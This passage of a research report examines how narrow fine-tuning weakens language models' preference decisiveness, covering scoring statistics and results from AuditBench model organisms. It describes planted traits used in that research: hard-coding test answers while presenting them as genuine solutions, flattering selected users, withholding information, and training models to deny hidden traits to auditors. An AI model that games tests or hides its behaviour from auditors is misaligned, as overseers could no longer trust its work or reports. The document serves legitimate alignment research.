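| Library, card game | 3 | 0.97 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| **Mean** | | **0.70** | | **0.43** |

The model still ranks the items in the same order, but its μ-decisiveness has fallen from 0.70 to 0.43, which is 61% of its original value. The drop is less than half because the error function levels off for the larger gaps.

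Suppose instead that training reverses the order, so the card game gets 1.5 and the library −1.5. The model now prefers the other option in every pair, but all six gaps are the same size as before, so μ-decisiveness is still 0.70.

### Checking for a shift in preferences

Decisiveness therefore needs a second figure beside it, a rank correlation with the starting model. One ranks the items by their fitted $\mu$ in each model and calculates Spearman's coefficient:

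$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items and $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks. The formula assumes there are no ties. In the example, halving the utilities leaves every rank the same, so $\rho = 1$. Reversing the order gives rank differences of 3, 1, −1 and −3. Their squares sum to 20, so $\rho = 1 - 120/60 = -1$. If training swapped only the library and the park, $\rho$ would be 0.8.

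The two figures together distinguish most of the possible outcomes:

| | High rank correlation | Low rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisiveness about the same** | Preferences retained | Preferences shifted |
| **Decisiveness much lower** | Preferences flattened in the same order | Flattened, and either shifted or too weak to rank reliably |

The last cell is ambiguous because weak preferences are hard to rank. As the utilities move closer together, small errors in the fit change more of the ranks, and the correlation drops even if the underlying order is the same. Running the whole panel twice on each model, with different random pairs, shows how much of the drop comes from this. Suppose the two runs correlate at 0.95 for the starting model but only 0.5 for the fine-tuned one, and the two models correlate with each other at 0.6. The standard correction divides 0.6 by $\sqrt{0.95 \times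 0.5}$, which gives about 0.87. Most of the apparent shift was noise. (Strictly, the correction applies to Pearson's correlation, which uses the utilities themselves, but it is a reasonable guide for ranks too.)

A baseline also helps in judging whether a correlation is low. Mazeika and colleagues compared their correlations between different wordings with those from randomly generated utilities. With 500 items, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would rarely fall outside the range from about −0.09 to 0.09. Exceeding that range is too easy a standard for a fine-tuned model, because even unrelated chat models tend to agree. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found a median Spearman correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models in their preferences over ten categories of question. Agreement on individual items would probably be lower, but if a fine-tuned model resembled its starting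 model no more than a competitor's model did, it would have changed a lot.

Nutter and colleagues define two statistics for their panel, μ-decisiveness and the cycle probability explained below. Neither would change if every preference reversed, so we can't tell from them alone whether the weakened preferences still favor the same options. This doesn't affect the conclusion that preferences became weaker.

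### Retention and the share of loss avoided

Models start from different levels of decisiveness, so it is useful to express the score after training as a fraction of the score before it:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{D_{\text{after}}}{D_{\text{before}}}$$

In the experiments by Nutter and colleagues, ordinary training on synthetic documents lowered Qwen3-14B's decisiveness from 65.3 to an average of 33.4 over four planted behaviours, a retention of 51%. It lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 84.8 to 41.6, a retention of 49%. Llama lost 43 points and Qwen lost 32, but both kept about half of their original decisiveness.

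Equal retention doesn't mean that the utilities shrank equally. If the utilities of the items follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, μ-decisiveness works out at

$$D_\mu = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(s).$$

On that assumption, Qwen's standard deviation fell from about 1.65 to 0.58 (35% of its original value), and Llama's from about 4.1 to 0.77 (19%). Llama began with such large gaps between utilities that many could shrink a lot before its choices became uncertain. These figures are rough because real utilities won't follow a perfect bell curve, but they are a reason to report the standard deviation of the fitted $\mu$ as well. Retention also can't fall to zero in practice, since even a model without preferences scores somewhat above zero.

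Judging a protective method requires three scores: one for the starting model, one after ordinary narrow training, and one after training with the protection.

$$\text{share of loss avoided} = \frac{D_{\text{protected}}-D_{\text{ordinary}}}{D_{\text{start}}-D_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

Nutter and colleagues tested a method called grafting, which learns the weight update on the pre-trained checkpoint and then adds it to the starting model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, scored 67.7 before training, 56.8 after ordinary training and 63.4 with grafting. Grafting avoided 6.6 of the 10.9 points lost in ordinary training, or 61%. Retention was 94% with grafting and 84% without it.

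A larger share doesn't necessarily mean a larger benefit. Grafting saved about 11 points on Qwen3-14B, more than on DeepSeek, but that was only 35% of a much larger loss. The share can also exceed 100%. A grafted version of the chat model OLMo-3-32B scored 63.4, slightly above the model's 61.3 before any narrow training. Describing such a result as no measurable loss is clearer than printing a share of 107% or more.

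When ordinary training does little damage, the share becomes unreliable. In one experiment with full-weight training, the starting model scored only 18, ordinary training reduced this to 11, and grafting reduced it to 14. The share is 43%, but because the scores are rounded to whole points, it could be anywhere between 29% and 57%. Researchers should always report the three scores next to the share. They should also report how strongly the intended trait took hold, because a method that taught the model nothing would avoid the whole loss.

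### Accuracy and cycles

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made more confident choices, but cautioned that confident choices could still be incoherent. Suppose a model picks the library over the park, the park over the sports car, and the sports car over the library, each with probability 0.9. The raw decisiveness is 0.8. No ranking is consistent with all three preferences, so the best fit gives the items equal utility, and μ-decisiveness is 0.

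A fall in μ-decisiveness can therefore mean either that the model's choices have softened or that they have stayed firm but no longer fit a single ranking. To tell which, one can ask both models about a fixed random set of pairs and compare the raw score with the fitted model's prediction for those same pairs. If the prediction has fallen but the raw score has held steady, the choices have become incoherent rather than indifferent.

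Fit accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the fitted utilities predict the model's majority choice. Mazeika and colleagues found that it rises with model size, but it is a poor measure of preference strength. In the four-item example, halving every utility leaves the predicted winner of each pair unchanged, so accuracy against the exact probabilities stays at 100%.

If researchers instead compare each prediction with a single sampled answer, the expected accuracy is $(1+D_\mu)/2$ when the fitted model is right, so it falls from 85% to 72% in the example. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are held out, since adaptively selected pairs are closer and harder to predict than random ones. Two accuracy figures are comparable only if the researchers chose the pairs and counted the answers in the same way.

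Cycle probability measures circular preferences directly. For three items $a$, $b$ and $c$, it is the chance that three independent choices form a circle in either direction:

$$p_{ab}\,p_{bc}\,p_{ca} + (1-p_{ab})(1-p_{bc})(1-p_{ca})$$

Here $p_{ab}$ is the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$. This measure responds to weak preferences as well as circular ones. A model at chance scores $0.125 + 0.125 = 25\%$. If $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$ with probability 0.9, and $c$ beats $a$ with probability 0.1, the score is $0.081 + 0.009 = 9\%$, even though the majority choices form a consistent order. The circular model described above scores 73%.

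Applying these measures to the four-item example shows what each detects. The accuracy column compares predictions with exact probabilities, and the last column averages over all four sets of three items.

| Model | μ-decisiveness | Rank correlation with the starting model | Accuracy of predicted winners | Cycle probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 1 | 100% | 6% |
| Utilities halved | 0.43 | 1 | 100% | 17% |
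| Order reversed | 0.70 | −1 | 100% | 6% |

Published figures for cycles are hard to compare because they depend on which items researchers group together. Mazeika and colleagues drew sets of three at random and found cycle probabilities below 1% for the largest models. Autenrieth also used random sets and reports that 99.78% of GPT-5.1's had no cycle, although the fitted utilities predicted only 92.79% of its pairwise choices. Both figures can be right, because most random sets contain at least one pair in which the model strongly prefers one item, which makes a cycle unlikely, while accuracy counts every mistake on a close pair.

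Nutter and colleagues instead took 1,000 sets of items that were next to each other in the fitted ranking. This is a much harder test, because neighbours among 500 items have almost the same utility. If the Thurstonian model were exactly right, their cycle probability would be close to 25% however decisive the language model was. The result gives some information about local consistency but is a poor measure of a general loss of preferences. Random sets are better for that, and they should be the same before and after training.

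### How certain is the score?

A different bank of 500 items would have produced a somewhat different score. To estimate how different, Nutter and colleagues use an item bootstrap, which reuses the existing items to imitate drawing new panels:

1. Draw 500 items at random from the original 500, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
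2. Keep the comparisons between the items in the draw, and give more weight to those whose items appear more than once.
3. Refit the utilities of both language models on the same draw.
4. Calculate the decisiveness of each and the difference between them.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Using the same draw for both language models makes the interval for their difference more precise. A draw with many easy choices, such as a kayak over an asteroid impact, raises both scores, and much of that effect cancels when the scores are subtracted. The bootstrap resamples items rather than single comparisons because each item appears in about 50 comparisons, and treating those as independent would make the interval too narrow.

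To get an interval for retention, one calculates the ratio within each draw and takes the middle 95% of the ratios. Dividing the endpoints of two separate intervals would lose the benefit of pairing. The same method applies to the share of loss avoided, but that interval can be extremely wide if ordinary training caused little loss in some draws.

These intervals leave out several sources of error, most of which Nutter and colleagues list. The method assumes that the items are interchangeable draws from a larger collection, but researchers usually choose them by hand, and several may be near-copies, such as gifts of different sums of money. It also keeps the comparisons from the original run, although a new run would choose other pairs. Resampling the items doesn't remove order effects either. If each pair appeared in only one order, it can't show what the model would have answered in the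 other.

The intervals are also not adjusted for multiple comparisons. Four behaviours and two models give eight comparisons. If training had no effect on any of them and the results were independent, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero.

Variation between training runs is probably the most serious omission. Repeating the same narrow training with a different random seed gives a slightly different model, perhaps with a different decisiveness. The bootstrap uses only the models already trained, so a narrow interval around one fine-tuned model doesn't show how much a second run would differ. The DeepSeek result comes from a single training seed, so more resampling can't measure this variation. For Qwen and Llama, Nutter and colleagues also ran a paired test across the four planted behaviours, which captures some of the variation between runs but mixes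 it with differences between the behaviours. Separating the two requires several runs on the same data, with each run's decisiveness reported individually.

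## How much decisiveness fine-tuned models have lost

Direct measurements of lost decisiveness come mainly from two studies. Arcadia Alignment tested models that other researchers had trained and released, and found that nearly all of them were less decisive than the models they started from. Nutter and colleagues trained their own models with one basic recipe, which let them estimate the loss more reliably. Two of their main models lost about half of their decisiveness, and a third lost about a sixth. Both studies draw on the same bank of items, so a flaw in it would affect both sets of results.

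### Three families of released models

Arcadia Alignment's note reports two to three weeks of exploratory work on three public families of fine-tuned models.

- **Open Character Training** models play a character, such as a poetic, mathematical or loving one. Their developers first used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one. They then fine-tuned each model on conversations it had held with itself and on its reflections about itself, with a written constitution as a guide.
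- **AuditBench** models hide a behaviour, such as a secret loyalty, for auditors to find. Their developers planted the behaviour with synthetic documents, then trained the models not to confess to it.
- **Emergent misalignment** models learned from narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, and then behaved badly on unrelated subjects too. Researchers have made them with several training methods and in a range of sizes.

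Almost every model in the three families was much less decisive than its starting model, even when the starting model already scored low. The training methods have little in common, and only AuditBench uses synthetic documents, so the loss can't be specific to training on them.

The Open Character Training and AuditBench models each went through two rounds of training but were tested only after the second, so their scores don't show which round reduced their decisiveness. There was also no comparison model trained through the same steps on harmless data.

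Decisiveness fell consistently across the different sizes of emergent misalignment models, but it fell less where the starting model was weak. The drops were smaller partly because a model that starts with a score of 0.2 can't lose 0.4.

Arcadia Alignment ran four other tests on the same models:

- MMLU, the general knowledge exam.
- IFEval, which gives instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword.
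- XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, to see whether the model refuses too much.
- Perplexity on a million tokens of web text. This is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between at each step, so a higher figure means worse prediction.

Instruction-following dropped and perplexity rose. Most of the fine-tuned models did well on MMLU, but each fell well short of its starting model on at least one test.

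Arcadia Alignment wants developers to run a wider range of checks, but warns against treating the scores as targets. A developer could raise a model's decisiveness and IFEval scores again, and the model could still behave unlike any that a company would release.

### Broken reasoning and leaked training text

The researchers found two further problems when they read the models' answers. One affected reasoning models, which normally write out their thinking in a marked block before they answer. AuditBench's "defer to users" model, built on Qwen3-14B, used this block correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100% before training. In some answers it filled the block with junk, such as a stray Chinese word for law enforcement, and in others it left out the markers. It still seemed to reason effectively when the researchers forced it to use a thinking block, so it had apparently lost the habit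 of using the block more than the ability to reason.

The other problem was that models brought up their training text in response to unrelated prompts. Several AuditBench models had been trained on documents about a fictional system called PRISM-4. When asked what had inspired the author to write "this book", with no book specified, the "flattery" model replied that the author had drawn on the social dynamics around PRISM-4. Another model, given only the words "Imagine a world", continued with a complaint that systems like PRISM-4 give opaque answers about their internal logic.

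Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from the Qwen models, without any system prompt that mentioned PRISM-4, and found that 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, Nexus. Some of the prompts were about AI, where a mention might be understandable, but in 41% of a sample of 300 of these mentions, the prompt had no connection to AI, technology or the model's identity. If the sample is representative, about 6% of all completions brought up the fictional system or its maker in response to an unrelated prompt. About half of these out-of-place mentions also described the model's own hidden behaviour as if it were documented fact.

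Both failures make it more plausible that narrow training affected these models well outside its subject, as the decisiveness scores also suggest. But neither measures preferences, since a model could mention PRISM-4 in every answer and still choose the library over the sports car every time.

### Objections to the June results

Commenters on the note disputed much of this evidence, though they said little about decisiveness. One argued that perplexity is a poor test of an assistant, because a high value isn't clearly bad in a model trained to answer questions. That is a fair objection to comparing an assistant with a pre-trained checkpoint, but it is weaker here because the starting models were also assistants. A rise in perplexity still shows that narrow training changed how the model predicts ordinary text, although the change may not matter to users.

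The same commenter thought that many of the lower benchmark scores followed from the traits themselves. MMLU fell noticeably only in models that would not be expected to do well on exam questions, such as the poetic, flattering and humorous ones. A model with a strong character may ignore a formatting instruction to stay in character, and one trained heavily for goodness will probably refuse a few more harmless requests. But the commenter found the lower IFEval score of a Llama 3 8B model trained for "goodness" surprising and possibly a bad sign.

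This objection is convincing for the poetic model, but it doesn't easily extend to decisiveness. Being poetic or loving doesn't imply having no preference between a library and a sports car. If anything, a model with a vivid character should have stronger tastes than a plain assistant.

Arcadia Alignment partly agrees with its critics about what model organisms are for. Its note distinguishes severe organisms, which show the unwanted trait strongly and suit worst-case tests of safety measures, from natural ones, which resemble models that might arise in practice. Its criticism applies to research that uses natural organisms to learn how a trait fits into an otherwise normal model.

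One of AuditBench's developers replied that they had trained these models without reasoning, because it's harder to stop a model from revealing its planted trait when it reasons aloud. For the Qwen models, they had written a new chat template without thinking markers, which probably explains the broken reasoning. They hardly used the Qwen models, and their core results came from Llama. The developer would be somewhat surprised to see the same failures in other reasoning models with planted traits.

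Another commenter had seen similar damage elsewhere. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on answers with an empty reasoning block can harm it badly. When they trained all the weights of Qwen3-32B this way, nothing they tried kept it from losing its ability to reason. With LoRA the results varied, and some runs came out completely normal. The failure was real, but it probably came from the format of the training data rather than the planted behaviour. An accountancy firm could have the same problem if it fine-tuned a reasoning model on tax questions paired with bare answers.

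The missing reasoning can't explain all of the lost decisiveness. Llama-3.3-70B doesn't produce thinking blocks, and Nutter and colleagues found that it lost about half of its decisiveness too.

The evidence of leaked training text held up better. A small team of independent researchers commented that they had found similar leaks in many public model organisms outside AuditBench, including some with backdoors. They have the organism continue many text openings, then rank the continuations by how much more probable they are under the organism than under a trusted reference model. For many organisms, text that revealed the planted behaviour appeared among the top ten or top hundred continuations. An automated auditor given this ranked list identified the hidden behaviour of AuditBench models 73% of the time on average. The team worries that such leaks will make auditing tools look better than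 they are, since a truly deceptive future model wouldn't leak in this way.

### Halved in a controlled experiment

Nutter and colleagues avoided several of these problems by training the models themselves. They took four of AuditBench's sixteen planted traits and trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B on the documents for each, which made eight models. The traits were:

- *Animal welfare*: the model puts the interests of animals first, and withholds information from users who seem likely to harm them.
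- *Contextual optimism*: the model gives only positive feedback to users who claim to do AI safety research at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else.
- *Hard-coding test cases*: when a programming problem is too hard or impossible, the model writes code with the expected answers built in and presents it as a real solution.
- *Self-promotion*: the model describes AI systems, including itself, a little too favourably in borderline cases.

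None of these should affect a choice between most pairs of unrelated items, apart from the animal-related ones. The training was also fairly light by the usual standards, with a single pass through about 40,000 documents. These are the decisiveness scores after this training and before any attempt to make the models hide their trait:

| Planted trait | Qwen3-14B | Retention | Llama-3.3-70B | Retention |
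|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.3 | – | 84.8 | – |
| Animal welfare | 30.7 | 47% | 36.3 | 43% |
| Contextual optimism | 28.7 | 44% | 41.2 | 49% |
| Hard-coding test cases | 36.3 | 56% | 44.7 | 53% |
| Self-promotion | 37.8 | 58% | 44.4 | 52% |
| **Average of the four traits** | **33.4** | **51%** | **41.6** | **49%** |

A decisiveness score can also be read as the average probability of choosing the preferred item in a pair. This probability fell from 83% to 67% for Qwen3-14B and from 92% to 71% for Llama-3.3-70B. Even the least affected fine-tuned Llama model was far less decisive than the original Qwen3-14B, which is a fifth of its size.

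The fine-tuned models still had some firm preferences, but fewer than before. Nutter and colleagues plotted the strengths of the models' preferences for all 124,750 pairs and found that they had spread out more evenly between weak and strong. If the models had become indifferent to everything, the strengths would have clustered near zero. Qwen's choices among items of similar rank also became more circular, with the average cycle probability rising from 11.6% to 18.0%.

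Both models lost more decisiveness when fine-tuned for animal welfare or contextual optimism than for the other two traits. Fine-tuning also instilled these two traits most strongly. To measure this, Nutter and colleagues asked each model 200 questions that gave it a chance to show its trait, and had another language model score the answers from 0 to 100. In Qwen, the score rose by about 43 points for animal welfare and 38 for contextual optimism, compared with about 32 for each of the others. In Llama, it rose by 58 points for animal welfare and 82 for contextual optimism, compared with about 25 for the others.

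This fits the paper's remark that stronger expression of a trait often goes with greater damage. But the match isn't exact, because in Llama contextual optimism rose the most while animal welfare did the most damage. With only four traits per model, the match could also be a coincidence.

The size of the adapter mattered little. Nutter and colleagues retrained the Qwen model with contextual optimism at higher ranks, and its decisiveness was 28.7 at rank 64, 26.0 at rank 128 and 28.9 at rank 256. Each run lost more than 36 points, and the three scores differ by less than 3. That difference also gives a rough idea of how much the score varies between training runs, which they didn't measure directly.

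### Much smaller losses on benchmarks

The same models did only moderately worse on tests of capability. Nutter and colleagues averaged five scores: MMLU-Pro, IFEval, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and two tests of whether the model can handle an email inbox by writing correctly formatted commands. The average fell 5.9 points from about 81 for Qwen3-14B, and 6.1 points from about 79 for Llama-3.3-70B.

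Qwen's losses were spread across the tests. Its IFEval score fell from 84.0 to 77.8, and its score on one of the two email formats fell from 92.3 to 84.9. The planted traits themselves seem unlikely to explain the lower IFEval scores, because the score fell for all four traits, and caring about animals or promoting AI should not make a model miss a word limit. However, the drop is modest, and the test had only 200 questions.

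One other measure changed as much as decisiveness. When Nutter and colleagues asked the models about people, companies and objects they had made up for the test, Qwen3-14B gave them an average 59% chance of being real, up from 6% before training. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figure rose from 17% to 71%. None of the made-up things appeared in the training documents. The models kept most of their exam performance but lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, which suggests that ordinary benchmarks miss other changes besides the loss of decisiveness.

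### A smaller loss in a larger model

DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 84% of its decisiveness after Nutter and colleagues trained it on the animal welfare documents, whereas Qwen3-14B kept 47% and Llama-3.3-70B kept 43% on the same trait. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average probability of choosing the preferred item fell only from 84% to 78%. It is the largest model in the comparison, although its mixture-of-experts design uses only some of its parameters for each token.

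Size alone doesn't explain why DeepSeek kept more of its decisiveness, since Llama is five times the size of Qwen and kept no more than Qwen did. A high starting score doesn't explain it either, since DeepSeek and Qwen started within 3 points of each other. DeepSeek also differs from the other two in its architecture and its assistant training, which included large-scale reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Any of these differences could have protected its preferences. The result comes from a single training run on a single trait, so it shows that a large loss isn't inevitable but gives little evidence of why DeepSeek avoided one.

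Most losses in the paper's other experiments were closer to those of Qwen and Llama. For example, training Qwen3-14B on false facts lowered its score to 30.6.

### What a second round of training did

After training on the documents, the AuditBench recipe adds a second round that teaches the model to deny its trait when a user questions it. Nutter and colleagues repeated this round with two methods. One was supervised fine-tuning on about 4,100 conversations per trait, in which the model either hides the trait under pressure or displays it. The other was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) on about 2,800 conversations per trait, which makes good example answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

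Additional narrow training increased decisiveness with both methods, for all four traits and in both models. KTO raised the average from 33.4 to 37.5 in Qwen and from 41.6 to 48.2 in Llama. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 45.9 and 52.6. Qwen thus regained about 39% of what it had lost and Llama about 25%, although the training conversations had nothing to do with the items on the panel.

The models showed the planted trait more strongly after supervised fine-tuning than before, so they didn't recover by losing it. Qwen's average score on the trait questions rose from 60.9 to 75.2. But Qwen's belief in the world described by the documents weakened, and the probability it gave for PRISM-4 and its maker being real fell from 95% to 41%.

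Qwen didn't recover in general either. Its IFEval score, already down to 77.8, fell to 68.8 after KTO and 56.9 after supervised fine-tuning. Decisiveness rose while instruction-following fell, which is good evidence that they don't measure the same underlying damage, so a developer can't use one as a stand-in for the other.

The recovery may have come from returning to conversations after a long run of training on documents. But training on conversations doesn't always preserve decisiveness, since the Open Character Training models also learned from conversations and lost decisiveness. Testing this explanation would require a comparison model whose second round of training was ordinary chat, with no secret to keep.

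Arcadia Alignment tested finished AuditBench models, which had been through both rounds of training. Nutter and colleagues reported the halving in models trained only on the documents, so their figure probably overstates the loss in the finished models.

### Broad assistant training works in the other direction

The available evidence suggests that assistant training, which is far more extensive than narrow fine-tuning, strengthens a model's preferences rather than weakening them. A 2026 census of language models' one-word answers measured how widely the answers were spread, in bits. For OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, the spread fell from 5.88 to 2.44 bits during the supervised stage of assistant training, which is equivalent to going from about 59 equally likely answers to about 5.

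Broad supervised training made the model give a narrower range of answers, whereas narrow training left the models in the two preference studies less decisive than before. Counting one-word answers doesn't test decisiveness directly, since a model that nearly always names the same favourite animal could still choose inconsistently between two others. But both kinds of training can use the same objective, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't by itself weaken preferences. The content of the data, its variety, or the state of the model when training begins must make a difference.

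Arcadia Alignment's researchers have the impression that a model keeps an assistant character with mostly coherent preferences until the end of instruction training, and that further training might degrade it. They would like to investigate this. Even if they are right, it would still be unclear whether the data or the state of the model matters more.

### The measured losses, and what is missing

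The table collects Nutter and colleagues' results for ordinary training on AuditBench documents, with and without the second round. The Qwen and Llama scores are averages over four traits, and the DeepSeek score is for animal welfare alone.

| Model | Narrow training | Before | After | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Documents only | 65.3 | 33.4 | 51% |
| Qwen3-14B | Documents, then KTO | 65.3 | 37.5 | 57% |
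| Qwen3-14B | Documents, then supervised fine-tuning | 65.3 | 45.9 | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Documents only | 84.8 | 41.6 | 49% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Documents, then KTO | 84.8 | 48.2 | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Documents, then supervised fine-tuning | 84.8 | 52.6 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Documents only, one run | 67.7 | 56.8 | 84% |

Every row involves documents about a fictional AI system with an odd trait. Neither study tested the effect on decisiveness of ordinary task data, such as correct answers to tax questions, summaries of contracts or replies to customers. This is the most important gap, because most companies that fine-tune a model use data of this kind.

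The emergent misalignment models are the closest comparison to a model that an accountancy firm might fine-tune on tax examples. Some of them were trained on risky financial advice, written as user questions and assistant answers, which is the format the firm might use. But the advice was bad, and learning to give harmful answers may disturb a model's character in a way that learning to give correct ones doesn't. Training a second model on good financial advice would show how much of the lost decisiveness comes from the advice being harmful.

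The amount of data could matter as well. Each document-trained model had about 13 to 14 million tokens of training data, while a firm may have only a few thousand short examples. The firm's model could lose much less decisiveness than the models in the table, but at present the firm can find out only by running the panel on its own model before and after training.

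## Working out what a drop means

A lower decisiveness score can have several causes. The model's preferences may have weakened, but it may also be relying more on the position of the options, giving replies that no longer fit the format, or showing less confidence about everything. Each cause has its own test, and most of the tests reuse answers the panel has already produced.

### Stronger position bias

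Suppose one model picks the library over the sports car 80% of the time in either order, and another picks whichever option comes first 80% of the time. In both models, the likelier answer always has a probability of 0.8. But averaging over the two orders gives the first model a preference strength of 0.6 and the second a strength of 0. If training turned the first model into the second, the score would fall from 0.6 to 0 even though each answer was as certain as before.

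Position bias can also hide a preference that is still there. To separate the two, convert each probability to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are zero at an even split. Half the sum of the log-odds in the two orders measures the preference, and half the difference measures the position bias. For the hypothetical tax model, the library's figures are:

| | Log-odds, library first | Log-odds, library second | Preference | Position bias |
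|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.94 | 1.73 | 2.34 | 0.60 |
| After tax training | 1.10 | −0.62 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The bias grew by about 40%, but the preference shrank by 90%, so this model did lose most of its preference. If training had left the preference at 2.34 and raised the bias to 3, the strength calculated from the averaged probabilities would still have fallen from 0.8 to 0.34, even though the preference measured in log-odds would not have changed.

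For a whole panel, researchers can fit a position constant, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues do, and see how much of the drop remains. The constant can be large. Llama 3.3 70B, the most biased of their 20 models, would pick the first of two equally attractive questions to answer about 94% of the time, and would favour the first of two equally attractive work tasks by 257 to 1. Models that reasoned before answering were less biased. On the questions, their average bias was equivalent to choosing the favoured position 63% of the time, compared with 79% for models that didn't reason. Narrow training that breaks a model's reasoning could therefore increase its position bias.

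Position bias alone is unlikely to explain the halved score for Llama-3.3-70B, but it is harder to rule out for Qwen3-14B. This report's rough estimate assumes that the utilities follow a bell curve and that the starting models had no position bias. For Qwen to fall from 65.3 to 33.4 with its preferences intact, it would then have to pick the first of two equally attractive items about 96% of the time after training. Llama would have to do so more than 99.9% of the time, which exceeds even its bias on work tasks. A smaller increase in position bias could still explain part of the loss in either model. The scores that Nutter and colleagues published aren't corrected for order effects, so they don't settle the question, but fitting a position constant to the raw answers might.

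### A broken answer format

After narrow training, a model asked to answer "A" or "B" may instead open a reasoning block, start a sentence or continue a document. The probabilities of "A" and "B" could then be nearly equal for reasons unrelated to its preferences about libraries.

If the combined probability of the two letters has fallen from 0.8 to 0.02, the panel needs fixing before anyone interprets the score. Researchers can also recompute decisiveness using only the questions where both models give the letters a combined probability above, say, 0.5. If most of the drop disappears, the format probably caused it. However, the selected questions may be unusually easy, because a model may be most likely to answer with a letter when it has a firm preference.

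The chat template and reasoning blocks need a separate check. Arcadia Alignment saw broken reasoning in AuditBench's Qwen models both with and without system prompts, so changing the system prompt is unlikely to fix it. A better test is to supply a correctly formatted reasoning block, let the model fill it in, and then sample its answer. If the preferences return, the model still had them but had stopped using the reasoning format correctly.

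Decisiveness can differ widely between versions of a model even before any narrow training. Nutter and colleagues measured a decisiveness of 61.3 for the ordinary chat version of OLMo-3-32B but only 33.2 for its reasoning version, though both descend from the same pre-trained checkpoint. The more likely explanation seems to be that a first-token reading suits a model badly when that model normally thinks before it answers. Nutter and colleagues suspected a format problem of this kind in the same model's answers about what is real. It's also possible that training a model to reason roughly halves the strength of its preferences.

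Sampling full replies gives a more direct answer, and on those belief questions it confirmed the damage. Measured by token probabilities, the gap between real and made-up things fell from 86 points in the starting Qwen model to 44 after document training and KTO. In sampled replies, it fell from 98 points to 51. Token probabilities therefore understated the gap both before and after training, and slightly understated the loss. The same comparison on the preference panel would be valuable, and a few hundred questions would be enough to detect a large discrepancy.

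### Less confidence in every answer

Training could also make a model less consistent in all its choices between two options, including those about plain facts. Asked whether Oslo or Madrid is further north, it might still favor Oslo but choose it 80% of the time instead of 99%. Its preferences would weaken too, but calling this damage to preferences in particular would be misleading.

To test for this, researchers can write a second panel made up of factual questions in the same format, with two options, the same letters and the same instruction to reply with only one letter. The right answer should be A as often as B. The questions should range from easy to hard, so that the starting model's confidence varies about as much as it does on the preference panel. A set of very easy questions would hide moderate softening, because probabilities near 1 barely move.

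Log-odds are again the right scale for the comparison. Suppose the probability of the correct answer on a typical factual question falls from 0.95 to 0.85, which shrinks its log-odds to 59% of their earlier value. The same shrinkage would lower the library's probability from 0.90 to about 0.78 and the strength of the preference from 0.8 to 0.57. If the strength measured on the panel is 0.1, general softening explains less than half of the fall.

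Accuracy on the factual panel helps explain a drop in confidence. If accuracy holds, the model has kept its factual knowledge and its answers have only become more random. Sampling at a lower temperature would undo much of that randomness. If accuracy falls too, the training has damaged the model's knowledge or its ability to read the question, so its preferences are unlikely to be intact.

Existing results only partly address this possibility. Nutter and colleagues tested whether models still represented true and false statements differently after training. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and fitted them on the starting models. On plain factual statements, the Qwen probes ranked a true statement above a false one 100% of the time before ordinary document training and 96.8% to 98.5% of the time after it, depending on the planted trait.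 Qwen seems to have retained these facts, but the rankings don't measure how confidently it would answer questions about them.

Their belief questions do not rule out general softening, in which every answer drifts towards 50/50. Qwen gave real things an average 91% chance of being real both before and after the training, while its belief in made-up things rose steeply. Softening alone would have lowered the 91% figure. But if the model had also become readier to call anything real, the two changes would cancel out for real things and add up for made-up ones, producing the same pattern. A balanced factual panel avoids this problem, because a general readiness to say "real" would not affect whether the model chose Oslo or Madrid.

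### What remains is a loss of preference

A drop that survives these tests is probably a real flattening of preferences. If it is, the model's choices should move towards 50/50 within each order of the options, and the drop should reappear with a second wording of the question. Preferences against items that almost everyone rejects should weaken too, though less visibly. A model that has only stopped distinguishing between a library and a park may still choose both over an asteroid impact. Its preferences have weakened less than those of a model that no longer consistently rejects the asteroid impact.

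The tests fit into a short procedure:

1. Compare the combined probability of the two letters before and after training, and sample a few hundred full replies from each model. If the format has broken, repair it and run the panel again, because the remaining tests depend on readable answers.
2. Separate the results by order and fit a position constant. Recalculate decisiveness from the utilities with the constant removed.
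3. Run the factual panel and work out how much of the remaining drop general softening would produce.
4. On a fixed set of pairs, check whether the choices have become softer or have stayed firm and become circular.
5. Compare both scores with what a model without any preferences would get on the same panel.

It's best to report how much of the drop each step removes, because several causes can be present in one model. For example, if a score falls from 65 to 33 and correcting for position bias raises the lower figure to 45, the remaining 20-point drop is still substantial.

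### The score of a model with no preferences

Step 5 is necessary because a model without preferences can score above 0 when each pair appears in only one order. If the model favours one position, items that happen to appear there more often win more often, and this effect is still noticeable with 50 comparisons per item.

The figures below are estimates of the size of that residue for the panel that Nutter and colleagues ran, based on the settings in their paper. The paper doesn't report these figures, and they don't come from a run of its code.

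1. Suppose the model gives the first option a probability of $0.5+b$, whatever the items are. For an 80% bias, $b=0.3$, and for a complete bias, $b=0.5$. With a random order, each comparison moves an item's result up or down by $b$ with equal chance.
2. Over $n=50$ comparisons, the item's average result therefore differs from an even split by a random amount with standard deviation $b/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.042 for the 80% bias and 0.071 for the complete bias.
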